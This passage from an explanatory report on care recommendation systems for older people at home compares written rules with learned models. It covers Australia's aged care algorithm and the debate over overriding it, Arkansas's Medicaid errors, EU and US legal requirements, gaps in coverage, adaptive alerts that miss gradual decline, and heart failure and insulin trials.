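Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that the algorithm is likely to be inaccurate because each of the 11 tools has an error rate and the errors compound. This does not necessarily follow, because independent errors partly cancel out when a calculation adds up several measurements, and an assessor may not use all 11 tools. The article's stronger objection is that there are no studies of how well the integrated assessments predict the services people go on to use and how they fare. Such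 a study could settle much of the argument about accuracy, which publishing the equations could not do.

### The case for consistency

The department argues that aged care money is limited and that a standard calculation shares it out consistently and fairly. Consistency matters to people who need care, because if assessors choose the level, two women with the same needs may get different budgets when one has a more generous assessor or a daughter who argues better. An unrestricted override could bring those differences back. It could also cost more, since families have much more reason to complain about a level that is too low than one that is too high.

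However, a rule that gives the same result to everyone with the same answers can still be wrong about all of them. It also gives the same result to people who differ in ways the questionnaire does not record. The Inspector-General accepts that the algorithm is meant to make assessments consistent, but counts it among the features that also ration access and limit spending. If the budget influenced where the boundaries between levels were set, an explanation that mentions only clinical need would omit part of the reason for the decision.

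Rae also defends the system as faster, saying in October 2026 that the median wait for an assessment was under a month, down from as long as ten months under the old system. This compares a typical wait now with some of the longest before. The Audit Office gives an average wait of 53.5 days in October 2025, when about 113,150 people were waiting. Even by that figure, waits have probably improved, but this doesn't show that removing the override was the cause. Assessors still have to question each person, and an override would take extra time only when they disagreed with the output.

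### Escalation instead of an override

The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. The Weekly Times reports that the government accepted six of the ten recommendations, while Rae said the department had accepted the others "at least in principle".

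Parliament has instead legislated for an escalation pathway, due to start on 11 January 2027. An assessor will be able to advise that the IAT is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions. If a delegate in the department agrees, the case can go to what Rae calls "an alternate clinically informed approach".

| | Override recommended by the Ombudsman | Escalation from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
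| Ground | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests | The tool cannot properly assess the person's complex conditions |
| What the delegate may do | Replace the result | Accept that the tool is unsuitable, which opens another form of assessment |

The difference could decide the outcome for the woman at the door. Early dementia is common among people who need home care, and an official might well conclude that the tool can assess it. Her daughter could show that level 4 does not cover the nights and still fail to meet the test for escalation. She probably could not start the process either. Rae expected assessment organisations to initiate escalation in "a very small number of cases", according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), recorded in July while the design was still under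 discussion.

Pressure for a broader power continued in November. The Senate's Community Affairs References Committee had been examining the programme for a year, and the Parliament of Australia's *Support at Home Program* lists the committee's reporting date as 24 November 2026. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) says the committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) describes an interim report that calls for immediate changes to the law, and says the committee blamed flawed scoring for delays and for people entering hospitals and care homes too early. The Inspector-General attributes the same harms to several causes, including long waits, rising prices and the fees people must pay, so it is uncertain how much of the harm is due to the algorithm.

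Yesil Science also points out that an override does not fix the scoring, so the next person with the same answers gets the same wrong level. An override helps only people whose assessor notices a problem and is willing to act. The government has announced an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, with a report due in the first half of 2027. If assessors could override the output and had to record why, the reviewers would have a list of cases in which the rules seemed to fail.

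### Arkansas: the errors that came out in court

Arkansas had made a similar change nearly ten years earlier. Nurses there had used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In 2016 the state replaced their judgement with an algorithm that used an assessment to sort people into groups and assigned hours to each group.

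Colin Lecher (2018), in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, an investigation for The Verge, describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who needed help to get out of bed and to eat. Her care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The assessor could tell her little about why. Other people who lost hours were told that the computer had made the decision. Scoring a three instead of a four on a few assessment items could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month.

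The algorithm was explicit enough for an expert to check by hand, and errors emerged once lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas took the state to court. The software company that installed the system had used a version that did not account for diabetes. The system had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly lowering their hours.

Both errors occurred without machine learning, and a faithful rule trace would have exposed them to a reader who knew what the rules were supposed to be. The people who knew that a client had diabetes did not have the rules, and the officials who did apparently saw no reason to recheck individual cases. In 2018 an Arkansas state court struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice. The court could have done so even if the algorithm had been coded perfectly,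 since its decision was based on how the state had adopted it.

### What the law requires

US Medicaid regulations already require a notice of reduced services to give the reasons for the reduction and the specific regulation that supports it, however the agency reached its decision. A notice that only reports a new assessment and a lower number of hours gives the recipient very little to dispute at a hearing.

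The European Union's AI Act creates a more specific right, but it may not cover hand-written rules. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them and is based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare.

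A family's right to an explanation then depends on whether the algorithm counts as an AI system, and a simple one may not. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and its introductory text excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". ACCENT's rule for the front door would very probably fall outside this definition. An expert system that reasons from encoded knowledge may fall inside it, because the same text counts some knowledge-based methods as inference. An algorithm like the IAT would be hard to classify if a European authority used one. People wrote much of it, but its equations probably contain numbers fitted to data, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of established methods such as linear regression.

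European data protection law fills part of this gap. The General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data that have legal or similarly significant effects, whether a person wrote the rules or software learned them from data. People subject to these decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that this means explaining the procedure and principles applied to the person's data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. In 2023 the court had ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. That ruling would seem to apply when a delegate must approve whatever level the software returns, even though a person signs the decision.

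The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, covers which software the agency regulates as a medical device. Under US law, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a device if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA advises developers to describe the intended patients, inputs, logic and supporting evidence in plain language, and to point out missing data. Rules written by people make this easier, but a learned system can also meet the condition if its developer provides enough information for a real review.

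The condition protects the professional's ability to disagree, so it would help little if an assessor had to accept the output. It gives patients and families no right to see anything. The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so software that advises a family carer does not qualify. The daughter might get a product that the FDA has reviewed as a device, but the guidance does not entitle her to an explanation of why the product told her mother to go back to bed.

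## Coverage: the people and situations for which rules have no answer

A family can check a rule only if somebody has written one for their situation. At 1.15 on Monday morning, the 82-year-old woman opens her front door, which triggers the night-wandering rule. On Tuesday she stays indoors and turns on the cooker. If nobody wrote a rule about the cooker, the software does nothing, and her daughter has no reasoning to inspect.

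### Three ways to count

A system's coverage depends on what one counts.

| Measure | Fraction |
|---|---|
| People | People who get at least one recommendation ÷ people the system is meant to serve |
| Situations | Situations in which at least one rule applies ÷ situations that arise |
| Items | Items the system ever recommends ÷ items available |

Coverage of people, items and situations can differ widely. A system that tells every client to drink water each morning reaches 100% of people. If that is the only message it sends from a library of 40, its item coverage is 2.5%. It also doesn't respond to anything that happens in the house.

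Torres, Garcia and colleagues tested rules about drinks, physical activity and sleep on data for 100 invented older people (*Wellbeing Recommender System, a User-Centered Framework for Generating a Recommender System*). The rules produced 523 recommendations, about five per person. The sleep rules cover everyone almost automatically, because they include messages for too little, too much and the right amount of sleep. The test provides little evidence about coverage of situations, because each invented person belonged to only one of eight types, so nobody was both frail and dependent on alcohol. Torres and colleagues want to remove this restriction.

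A recommender can give every user an answer and still give some of them wrong advice. Afanasieva, Platov and Medvedeva (2024), in *Recommender Algorithm for Supporting Self-Management of CVD Risk Factors*, describe a rule-based recommender that helps adults at home to prevent heart disease and strokes. They prove mathematically that it always returns a recommendation, since every input falls into at least one of five classes, including a class for people without risk factors. But their model uses zero both for a risk factor the user doesn't have and for a question the user left blank. A smoker who skips the smoking question therefore counts as a non-smoker and gets the wrong advice.

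Coverage and correctness need separate columns, as in this invented comparison over 100 nights.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small set of rules | 54 | 6 | 40 |
| Learned model | 70 | 30 | 0 |

The rules are right in 90% of the answers they give, and the model in 70%. Because the model answers more often, it gives more right answers in total, but also five times as many wrong ones.

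### Ten rules, then fifty

Another invented example shows how coverage grows as authors add rules. Suppose each rule tests four yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is night and whether a carer is in the house. Assume that each fact is true half the time, that all the facts are independent, and that no two rules test the same fact. One rule then applies in ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16 of situations, and *n* rules together cover

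1 − (15/16)ⁿ

of them. On average, *n*/16 rules apply at once.

| Rules | Situations covered | Average number of rules that apply | Situations in which two or more apply | Average number of pairs that apply together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 0.6 | 13% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 96% | 3.1 | 83% | 4.8 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 6.3 | 99% | 19.3 |

Increasing the number of rules from ten to fifty doubles the coverage and multiplies the number of overlapping pairs by 27. Most of these pairs may be harmless, but the two rules in any pair could contradict each other. ACCENT resolves such conflicts with more written rules, which add to the rule writers' work.

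Rule writers can avoid overlaps by arranging the questions in a tree, so that each situation leads to exactly one ending. However, a complete tree over 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million endings. Shorter rules also cover more situations. A rule that tests only whether the front door has opened covers every opening, including when someone lets a cat out.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic because confusion, broken sleep and falls tend to affect the same people. Sensible rule writers start with the common combinations, so ten well-chosen rules could cover far more than 48% of real nights. Clustering also concentrates conflicts between rules in people with several illnesses, since a dozen rules may apply to one of them on the same night.

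### Several illnesses at once

Clinical guidelines are written rules that usually cover one illness each, but many older people have several illnesses. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* summarises a 2005 study in which Boyd and colleagues applied the separate guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. She would take 12 medicines in 19 doses a day and have seven self-care tasks, while her clinician would have 18 tasks. Some treatments would work against others. Anti-inflammatory painkillers for her joints could raise her blood pressure, and hydrochlorothiazide for her blood pressure could raise her blood sugar.

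Each of her illnesses had a guideline, so a count of illnesses would put coverage at 100%. But there was a gap in coverage for the combination, because only one of the five guidelines, the one for diabetes, discussed patients who also had other chronic conditions.

Guidelines still cover few combinations of conditions. In *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions*, Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which sets clinical standards in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. They paired each guideline with 76 other conditions and looked for advice on each of the 4,256 pairs.

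| Pair | Possible | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions affect the same organ system | 397 | 120 (30%) |
| The conditions affect different systems | 3,859 | 259 (7%) |
| All pairs | 4,256 | 379 (9%) |

The 9% figure exaggerates the problem, because many pairs need no special advice, and Pretorius and colleagues do not expect a guideline to discuss every pair. All but one of the guidelines included some advice on a specific second condition, but only 11 mentioned multiple long-term conditions as such, and none had a section on them. An older set of Canadian guidelines, from 2012 to 2018, shows a similar pattern. *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?* (Tseng, Brar and colleagues, 2025) found that 72% of 2,509 recommendations dealt with a single disease.

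Writing advice for every combination of conditions is not feasible. The 77 conditions in the British review form 2,926 pairs and nearly 20 million sets of five. In *Is ‘too much medicine’ a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, Scherer and Burgers (2024), reporting for an international group of guideline developers, warn that a guideline for all combinations could run to thousands of pages, which seems too low given the number of combinations.

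Guideline writers have mostly responded with a different kind of rule, whose action is to start a conversation with the patient. In its guideline on multimorbidity (two or more long-term conditions), NICE tells clinicians to change their approach for any adult who takes 15 or more regular medicines, and to consider doing so for anyone who takes 10 to 14. This rule is as explicit as any in ACCENT. The 79-year-old woman, who takes 12 medicines, falls in the second group. Her clinician would ask how her illnesses and treatments affect her days and what matters most to her, then review her medicines and agree an individual plan with her. The plan may drop treatments that a single-disease guideline recommends.

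Software can support that conversation. In *Implementation of the German Clinical Practice Guideline for Multimorbidity*, Nothacker, Paucke and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found 20 guidelines on multimorbidity and the use of many medicines. They built a web tool for the German one. Patients answer questions about their goals, social life, treatments and health worries, and the doctor then discusses the answers and reviews the medicines with them. In a pilot trial with 120 patients, doctors followed the procedure for 89% of those assigned to the tool. The odds of a hospital admission were about half those under usual care, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.17 to 1.54, which is consistent with either a large benefit or considerable harm. The trial also excluded people who could not consent or use a mobile device, so it provides little evidence about patients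 with dementia.

Bochtler and Houta (2026), in *eHealth Approaches to Multimorbidity Management*, found that digital tools rarely reconcile competing recommendations systematically. Their search for studies up to May 2024 identified only seven projects that dealt with interactions between illnesses. One of them, ATMoSPHÄRE in Saxony, accepts any combination of illnesses because it recommends social services, not medical treatment, and so avoids the questions on which guidelines conflict.

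### What it costs to write knowledge down

SMART, a Chinese system for older people living at home, illustrates how much work a broad set of rules takes. It collects questionnaire answers and sensor data, identifies care problems and sends instructions to the older person, a relative or a professional. Guo, Xiao and colleagues report in *Development of a Knowledge Base for an Integrated Older Adult Care Model* (2025) that it now holds 141 care problems, 201 short-term objectives and 457 interventions.

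The team first interviewed 26 older people about their needs. It took the care problems from World Health Organization guidance and a standard list of nursing diagnoses, then searched the medical literature for interventions. Most of the studies were of low quality, so the team relied mainly on guidelines. Nine rounds of discussion produced 446 interventions. A panel of two experts in the care of older people, a physician and a nurse added four more, and a later update added seven. The initial work took about a year. Over the whole project, the team consulted the panel on its drafts in five rounds.

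The rules are detailed. For example, if a man cannot turn over in bed by himself and more than four hours have passed since his last recorded turn, the system messages his main carer with the instruction and the reason for it. The message also asks the carer to record the turn. If the carer forgets to record it, the system will presumably send another message.

Detailed conditions also leave gaps in coverage. One rule reminds people at risk of diabetic foot ulcers to check between their toes at seven each evening. It applies only if the person has normal scores for memory and thinking and can see fine detail. These conditions are reasonable because the person has to do the checking. But somebody with diabetes and early dementia gets no reminder from this rule, and needs a second rule that sends the reminder to a carer.

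To keep the work manageable, Guo and colleagues included only four common diseases: high blood pressure, coronary heart disease, diabetes and pneumonia. These include two of the five conditions of Boyd's patient. Advice for different diseases can conflict. For example, severe anaemia may call for a high-protein diet and chronic kidney failure for a low-protein one. The team therefore assigned every intervention to one of 13 categories, so that the system can compare all the dietary advice for one person. Conflicts between categories, such as between an exercise plan and a medicine that causes dizziness, would be harder to catch this way. The team has not yet tested whether the interventions help people, but plans a randomised trial.

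Rules for a narrower subject take less work to write, but they reach their limits sooner. Afanasieva and colleagues designed a recommender for European adults that covers 13 risk factors for heart disease and strokes. They acknowledge that it gives no advice on medicines such as statins, does not analyse trends, and leaves out stress, ethnicity and other illnesses that modify the risk. Two specialists judged its recommendations correct, and 15 users rated them highly, but the oldest user was 70. It would still give the woman of 82 advice, but with less evidence that the advice suits her.

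Hervás, Fontecha and colleagues (2013) needed more than 250 rules to encode a single European chart of heart risk in *Mobile Monitoring and Reasoning Methods to Prevent Cardiovascular Diseases*. A formula covers every combination of values in one line, and Afanasieva and colleagues use a newer version of the risk score as a formula. But a formula is harder to explain, because its numbers usually come from data and a patient cannot see why age should count for so much.

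Knowledge-based systems can also reason about cases that nobody listed. In an example from Hervás and colleagues, a patient with kidney failure is about to eat a herring. The system has no data on herrings except that they belong to the same family of fish as pilchards. Its data on pilchards show that they contain potassium, which is dangerous for this patient, so it infers that herrings may contain potassium too. One statement about a family of fish can cover dozens of dishes. The inference fails if members of the family differ in the relevant way, and the system can't make it unless the food on the plate has been identified. Hervás and colleagues say that their examples assume complete knowledge of the patient's context, which is rarely available in a real home.

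Another way to save effort is to write rules for one half of the task and automate the other. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Natural Language Processing Techniques to Provide Personalized Educational Materials*, matched patients with chronic diseases to health leaflets and articles. They wrote 80 rules to turn a patient's records into 33 scores, such as the severity of high blood pressure. They used software to extract keywords from the 88,746 documents because there were too many to label by hand. In a test with 50 patients and 100 documents, the top recommendation was suitable up to 97% of the time. The system also has access to the other documents, but the test did not measure how well it handles them.

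### What a learned recommender does without data

A learned recommender returns an output for almost any input in the right format, so by a simple count its coverage is close to 100%. That figure can hide three kinds of gaps in what the recommender has learned.

The first two are part of the cold-start problem. Wang and colleagues explain that collaborative filtering cannot make recommendations to a new user who has rated nothing, or recommend a new item that has too few ratings. Suppose a care provider launches a night-time visiting service, and the software gives it the starting vector (0, 0). Its predicted fit with every family is zero, so it appears at the bottom of every list. Families don't see it, so they don't rate it, and its vector stays at (0, 0). Content-based filtering can rank the new service by its description but still needs data on the user's preferences. A rule such as "offer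 night visits to clients who go out at night" works for a new client and a new service on the first day.

Rare conditions are harder to notice, because the user is not new and the model has plenty of data about other people. If a condition affects one client in 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 clients has a 61% chance of including nobody with it. A sample of 24,724 clients, the size of the Ontario rehabilitation study, would include about 12. The model may have learned nothing useful about them, but being wrong about all 12 would hardly change its average accuracy.

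The model's own confidence may give no warning. Take an invented model that estimates the chance that a household needs a visit from the number of times the front door opens at night:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − openings))

The model's training data came from homes where the door opened no more than four times a night. It gives a chance of 27% for two openings and 73% for four. If a client takes in a lodger who works shifts and the door opens ten times, the model returns 99.9%. This is the most confident of the three answers, even though the training data included no such household, because the formula continues the curve.

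Rules can fail in the same way. A rule that urges people to drink more when their intake is low would also apply to someone whose doctor has limited her fluids because of heart failure, unless the rule's author excluded such patients. NICE warns that the evidence behind single-condition guidance often comes from people who have no other long-term conditions and take fewer medicines. A frail patient can therefore meet a guideline's conditions exactly even though its evidence does not fit her. A reviewer can at least compare a rule's written conditions with the patient, whereas families and nurses can seldom see a model's training data.

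### Leaving the question to a person

When no rule matches, a rule-based system usually sends no message, so a carer can't tell an event at 1.15 in the morning that the rules don't cover from a quiet night. The gap becomes visible only if a designer adds a last rule, such as "if the cooker goes on at night and no other rule applies, tell the carer that the system has no advice". Australia's escalation pathway will give assessors a similar way to report a gap.

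Learned models can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. The simplest method compares the model's estimated chance of being right, *p*, with a threshold. If a wrong answer does harm *W* and passing the case to a person costs *A*, answering is better when

(1 − *p*) × *W* < *A*, or *p* > 1 − *A*/*W*

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a phone call to a care manager (*W* = 10, *A* = 1), the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If nobody is on duty and abstaining means waking an exhausted daughter, *A* might be 5, and the threshold falls to 50%. The figures below are invented, cover 100 nights and use *W* = 10.

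| Answer only above | Nights answered | Wrong answers | Nights passed to a person | Total harm if *A* = 1 | Total harm if *A* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100 | 15 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 70% | 80 | 7 | 20 | 90 | 170 |
| 90% | 55 | 2 | 45 | 65 | 245 |

The most cautious setting does the least harm when a care manager is on duty, but the most harm when the daughter is the only person to call. A visible "no rule applies" is therefore safer than a guess when somebody competent can take over without undue burden. Many homes have nobody like that at night, and people may soon ignore messages from a system that abstains 45 times in 100 nights.

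The threshold also works only if *p* is accurate. The front-door model, with its 99.9%, would pass almost any threshold. Designers therefore also need to check whether the new case resembles the training data. For the door model, a written rule against answering above four openings is enough. With hundreds of inputs, designers have to measure how far a case lies from its nearest neighbours in the data, and an unusual combination of ordinary values can still go undetected.

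### Asking a language model

Language models accept questions in ordinary words, so they seem well suited to situations that no rule covers. The daughter can describe the cooker, the dementia and the neighbour with the keys, and she will get a specific answer within seconds, even if no rule author foresaw that combination.

The 2026 tests by Afolabi and colleagues and by Wong give reasons to be cautious about relying on such answers. Laypeople missed differences in quality that doctors saw, so a family carer may be unable to tell a good answer from a poor one. A worried daughter's guess might also sway the model, as planted hints did in exam questions, though perhaps less strongly. Only one of Wong's three models showed a reliable postal-code effect, so test results for one model are a poor guide to how another will behave.

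None of these tests measured how often models correctly handle a gap in home care rules. Such a test is hard to build because the questions it needs have no written answers. Examiners would have to collect gaps from real households, ask several experienced nurses what they would do, and count "ask the care manager first" as a right answer where the nurses would want more information. They would also need to score how often a model asks for a missing fact, such as whether the cooker is gas or electric, before it gives advice.

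## Adaptivity: keeping up with a person whose needs change

Rules that fit a household well may fit it badly six months later. Suppose the 82-year-old woman has always gone to bed at 10 p.m., and her home system alerts her daughter if her mother is still up at 10.30. Then an old friend starts phoning in the evenings, and her bedtime moves to 11.30. The alert now goes off every night, although nothing is wrong.

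### Four abilities with one name

"Adaptive" can refer to any of four abilities, and a system may have some of them without the others.

| Ability | What changes | Example in her home |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting to the present situation | The facts the software works on | A light comes on when she gets up |
| Accepting edits | A rule or setting that a person rewrites | Her daughter moves the alert to midnight |
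| Fitting itself to one person | A value the software recalculates from her data | The expected bedtime drifts later |
| Revising general knowledge | What the system assumes about everyone | New evidence changes the warning signs for falls |

Written rules react well to events, since that is all an event-condition-action rule does. They are also easy to edit, as with ACCENT's templates. But someone or something has to rewrite a rule to fit it to one person or to add new medical knowledge. Another written rule can do this, such as "set the expected bedtime to the average of the last 30 nights".

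Learned models do not necessarily adapt better than rules. Many keep the same parameters until developers retrain them, so they react to tonight's sensor readings without learning from them. They are also hard to edit, because they have no parameter labelled "bedtime" that the daughter could change.

### A bedtime that moves by ninety minutes

The fixed rule sends a false alarm every night until somebody edits it. The daughter might do so after the third alarm, but if she doesn't know how, or has stopped reading the alerts, the false alarms continue indefinitely.

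A simple learner could instead keep an expected bedtime and close one tenth of the gap each night:

new expected bedtime = old expected bedtime + 0.1 × (actual bedtime − old expected bedtime)

The gap starts at 90 minutes and shrinks by a tenth with each nightly update, so after *n* nights it is 90 × 0.9ⁿ minutes, which is 43 minutes after a week and about 21 after two weeks. If the system sends an alert whenever she is more than 30 minutes late, it raises 11 false alarms and then stops. A daughter who noticed the problem would fix it sooner, but the learner adjusts without anyone having to notice.

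The same formula is dangerous when the change is a decline. Suppose the software also tracks how many minutes she spends walking about at night, again with a 30-minute margin. She starts at 10 minutes, and the figure rises by one minute every night. The expected value rises too, by a tenth of the gap between them each night. Once the gap reaches 10 minutes, both figures rise by one minute a night, so the gap never reaches 30. After 90 nights she is walking about for 100 minutes a night, and her daughter has received no alert. A written rule with a fixed limit of 45 minutes would have alerted her daughter on the 36th night.

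Changing the learning rate only moves the problem.

| Share of the gap closed each night | False alarms after the new bedtime | First alert about the wandering |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55 | Night 46 |
| 10% | 11 | Never |
| 30% | 4 | Never |

The formula cannot distinguish a new habit from a new illness, because both appear only as an increase in the number it receives. A designer can keep a fixed limit alongside the learning system, or compare each month with a month when the person was known to be well. Both options require someone to decide how large a number or increase is too much.

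### When the usual reading is already a bad one

*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) found the same fault in real data. It compared three ways of picking out readings that needed a response within a day, using 500 readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight that 340 chronically ill patients had sent from home. The first used fixed thresholds. The second compared each reading with the patient's previous 30 days, using a z-score (the distance from the patient's average divided by the usual spread). The third was a language-model agent that looked up the patient's diagnoses, medicines, past readings and notes before deciding.

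Three clinicians graded each of the 500 readings, and the majority grade counted as correct. All three disagreed on 33 readings, which left 467.

| Method | Caught, of 104 that needed a response | False alarms, of 363 that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 102 (98%) | 148 (41%) |
| Patient's own last 30 days | 19 (18%) | 22 (6%) |
| Language-model agent | 92 (88%) | 52 (14%) |

The personal baseline missed more than four fifths of the important readings because it treated chronically abnormal values as normal. If a patient's blood oxygen has averaged 86% for a month, another reading of 86% has a z-score of zero, although it would alarm most doctors.

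The agent had the best balance. Its advantage over the thresholds came from reacting to many more facts, not from learning from the patients, since it kept no memory from one reading to the next. The result needs some caution because Kim and colleagues mostly work for the company that developed the agent, they used past data, and the clinicians were unanimous on only 43% of the readings.

A personal baseline can work well in other patients. *Reducing clinically irrelevant alarms* (2018) reports that in people with stable heart failure, a simulated moving average of blood pressure and heart rate gave more accurate alarms than preset thresholds. The recent past is a fair guide to health in someone who is stable, but Kim's patients had a median of 19 recorded conditions.

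*DigiHEALTH* also uses z-scores to compare an older person's sleep, activity and drinking with their own earlier days. When it detects a change, it sends a questionnaire to check whether the change is real and find its cause. This should filter out many false alarms, such as those caused by a new bedtime. The questionnaire cannot reveal a decline that is too gradual to trigger it.

### Written and learned alerts in heart failure

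Some of the most direct comparisons of written and learned alerts come from heart failure. The heart pumps too weakly, fluid builds up, and a patient can get worse within days. Telemonitoring programmes ask patients to send their weight, blood pressure and symptoms from home so that staff can step in before a patient needs hospital care. The traditional alert is a written rule about sudden weight gain, and Aarts and Goode note that such rules produce many alerts but miss many cases.

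*Artificial Intelligence to Prevent Mobile Heart Failure Patients Decompensation in Real Time* (Larburu Rubio, Escolar and Lozano, 2018), an early comparison from the Basque public health service, used 44 months of data from 242 patients. The learned model cut false alerts from 28.64 to 7.8 per patient per year. It used the rules' alerts as inputs, so it did not replace the rules. Its AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen day before a crisis than to a randomly chosen ordinary day, was only 67%, where guessing would score 50%. With an AUC that low, some of the fall in false alerts probably meant missing crises too.

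More data did not help much. In *Prediction and Analysis of Heart Failure Decompensation Events Based on Telemonitored Data*, Kerexeta, Larburu and colleagues (2023) trained new models on eight years of records from the same programme, without the rules' alerts. The best model reached an AUC of 69% on test patients. Its high-risk warnings were right 67% of the time, but in data that kept only 4,000 of 127,878 ordinary days. At the original proportions, about 6% of those warnings would be right. The programme also excluded people with dementia.

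A learned model needs upkeep as much as a rule does, because it can go out of date through **drift**, a change in the data or in what they mean after training. The hospital's records changed in both ways. In 2018 the hospital began to record how much urine patients passed. In the second half of the programme it stopped documenting crises treated at home, so "crisis" came to mean only a hospital stay or an emergency visit. A model trained on the early years would have learned to predict crises treated at home as well, which the later records left out. *DigiHEALTH*, published five months after the new models, still describes a heart failure tool trained on the 242 patients from 2014 to 2018.

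The most favourable result for learning comes from a German study, *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation* (2024). Hinrichs, Meyer and colleagues used data from TIM-HF2, a randomised trial in which written rules set the order in which staff reviewed patients each day. They trained a neural network on 570 patients and tested it on another 195.

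| | Written rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for a hospital stay within seven days | 0.727 | 0.855 |
| Hospital stays detected if staff review the top 10% each day (simulated) | about 71% | 81% |

The learned model clearly did better, though the comparison may be a little unfair to the rules because staff in the trial acted on what they saw. If a rule put a patient at the top of the list and a nurse then prevented the hospital stay, the rule's warning would appear in the data as a false alarm. Hinrichs and colleagues also had no data on patients from outside the trial, which ended in 2018.

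*An artificial intelligence (AI)-based approach to post-hoc vital signs processing* (2026) describes TIM-HF3, a newer study that will test whether the network still performs as well by running the same algorithm on patients recruited in 2023 and 2024. The target is for staff who review about 30% of patients each day to see at least 95% of those who are hospitalised at some point in the week before their admission.

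An accurate warning helps only if the response to it is effective. In the ALLEVIATE-HF trial, 711 patients had a monitor implanted under the skin, and for half of them nurses used an algorithm's risk warnings to adjust the drugs that remove fluid. The American College of Cardiology's *ALLEVIATE-HF* (2026) reports that this was safe but did not reduce cardiovascular events. TIM-HF2, which used written rules, cut deaths by 30% compared with usual care, according to Kim and colleagues, who credit the doctors on duty around the clock. The two trials differ in too many ways to show which algorithm is better, but the staff probably mattered more than the algorithm.

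Fixed thresholds remain in use. *Frailty-Based Remote Monitoring in Older Adults With Heart Failure* describes a programme for about 568 older people in which predefined thresholds turn questionnaire answers into green, orange or red alerts. Specialist nurses then phone the patient, and relatives or care workers fill in the questionnaire for those who can't. A nurse who knows the patient can adapt to their needs, although the software does not.

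### An insulin dose that adjusts itself

Insulin dosing is a good test of how well a recommender fits a person because the right dose changes with the person. A standard calculator divides the carbohydrate in a meal by a personal ratio, then corrects for the current blood glucose. If one unit of insulin covers 10 grams, a meal of 60 grams needs 6 units. If the person starts walking every day and one unit now covers 12 grams, the right dose is 5 units, but the calculator will keep calculating 6 until somebody changes the ratio.

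The Advanced Bolus Calculator for Diabetes (ABC4D) stores past meals as cases, retrieves one that resembles the current meal, and automatically revises the stored settings based on the person's glucose levels afterwards. It is a knowledge-based recommender because it reasons from described cases, so adapting automatically does not require a neural network.

*Advanced Diabetes Management Using Artificial Intelligence and Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* reports promising early results. The method improved glucose control in a simulation with 20 virtual patients, and 10 adults had fewer episodes of low glucose after meals in a six-week study with no randomised comparison.

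*Safety and efficacy of an adaptive bolus calculator for Type 1 diabetes* (2023) reports a randomised crossover trial that found no benefit from the adaptive calculator over a non-adaptive one. Participants used each calculator for 12 weeks, in random order, with six weeks between. Of the 37 adults randomised, 33 provided data for the analysis.

| | Adaptive | Non-adaptive | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
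| Median change in share of daytime with glucose in range | +0.1 points | +1.9 points | 0.53 |
| Median share of meal doses accepted | 78.7% | 93.5% | 0.009 |

In *Clinical evaluation of an adaptive decision support system for insulin dose adjustment* (Unsworth, 2023), participants overrode the adaptive calculator more often than the non-adaptive one, and cut its doses by more when they did. Their satisfaction with treatment also rose less with the adaptive version. The phone adjusted doses without a clinician's approval, which could save clinic time but may have left people with a dose that had changed since last week and nobody to ask about it. Some of the adapted doses may have been too high, so participants were not necessarily wrong to override them.

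A similar system, PEPPER, did no better in another crossover trial against a standard calculator, described in *Safety and Feasibility of the PEPPER Adaptive Bolus Advisor and Safety System* (2021). *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.5% of time in range against 58.4%, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.27). The PEPPER trial ended early because a device went off the market, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

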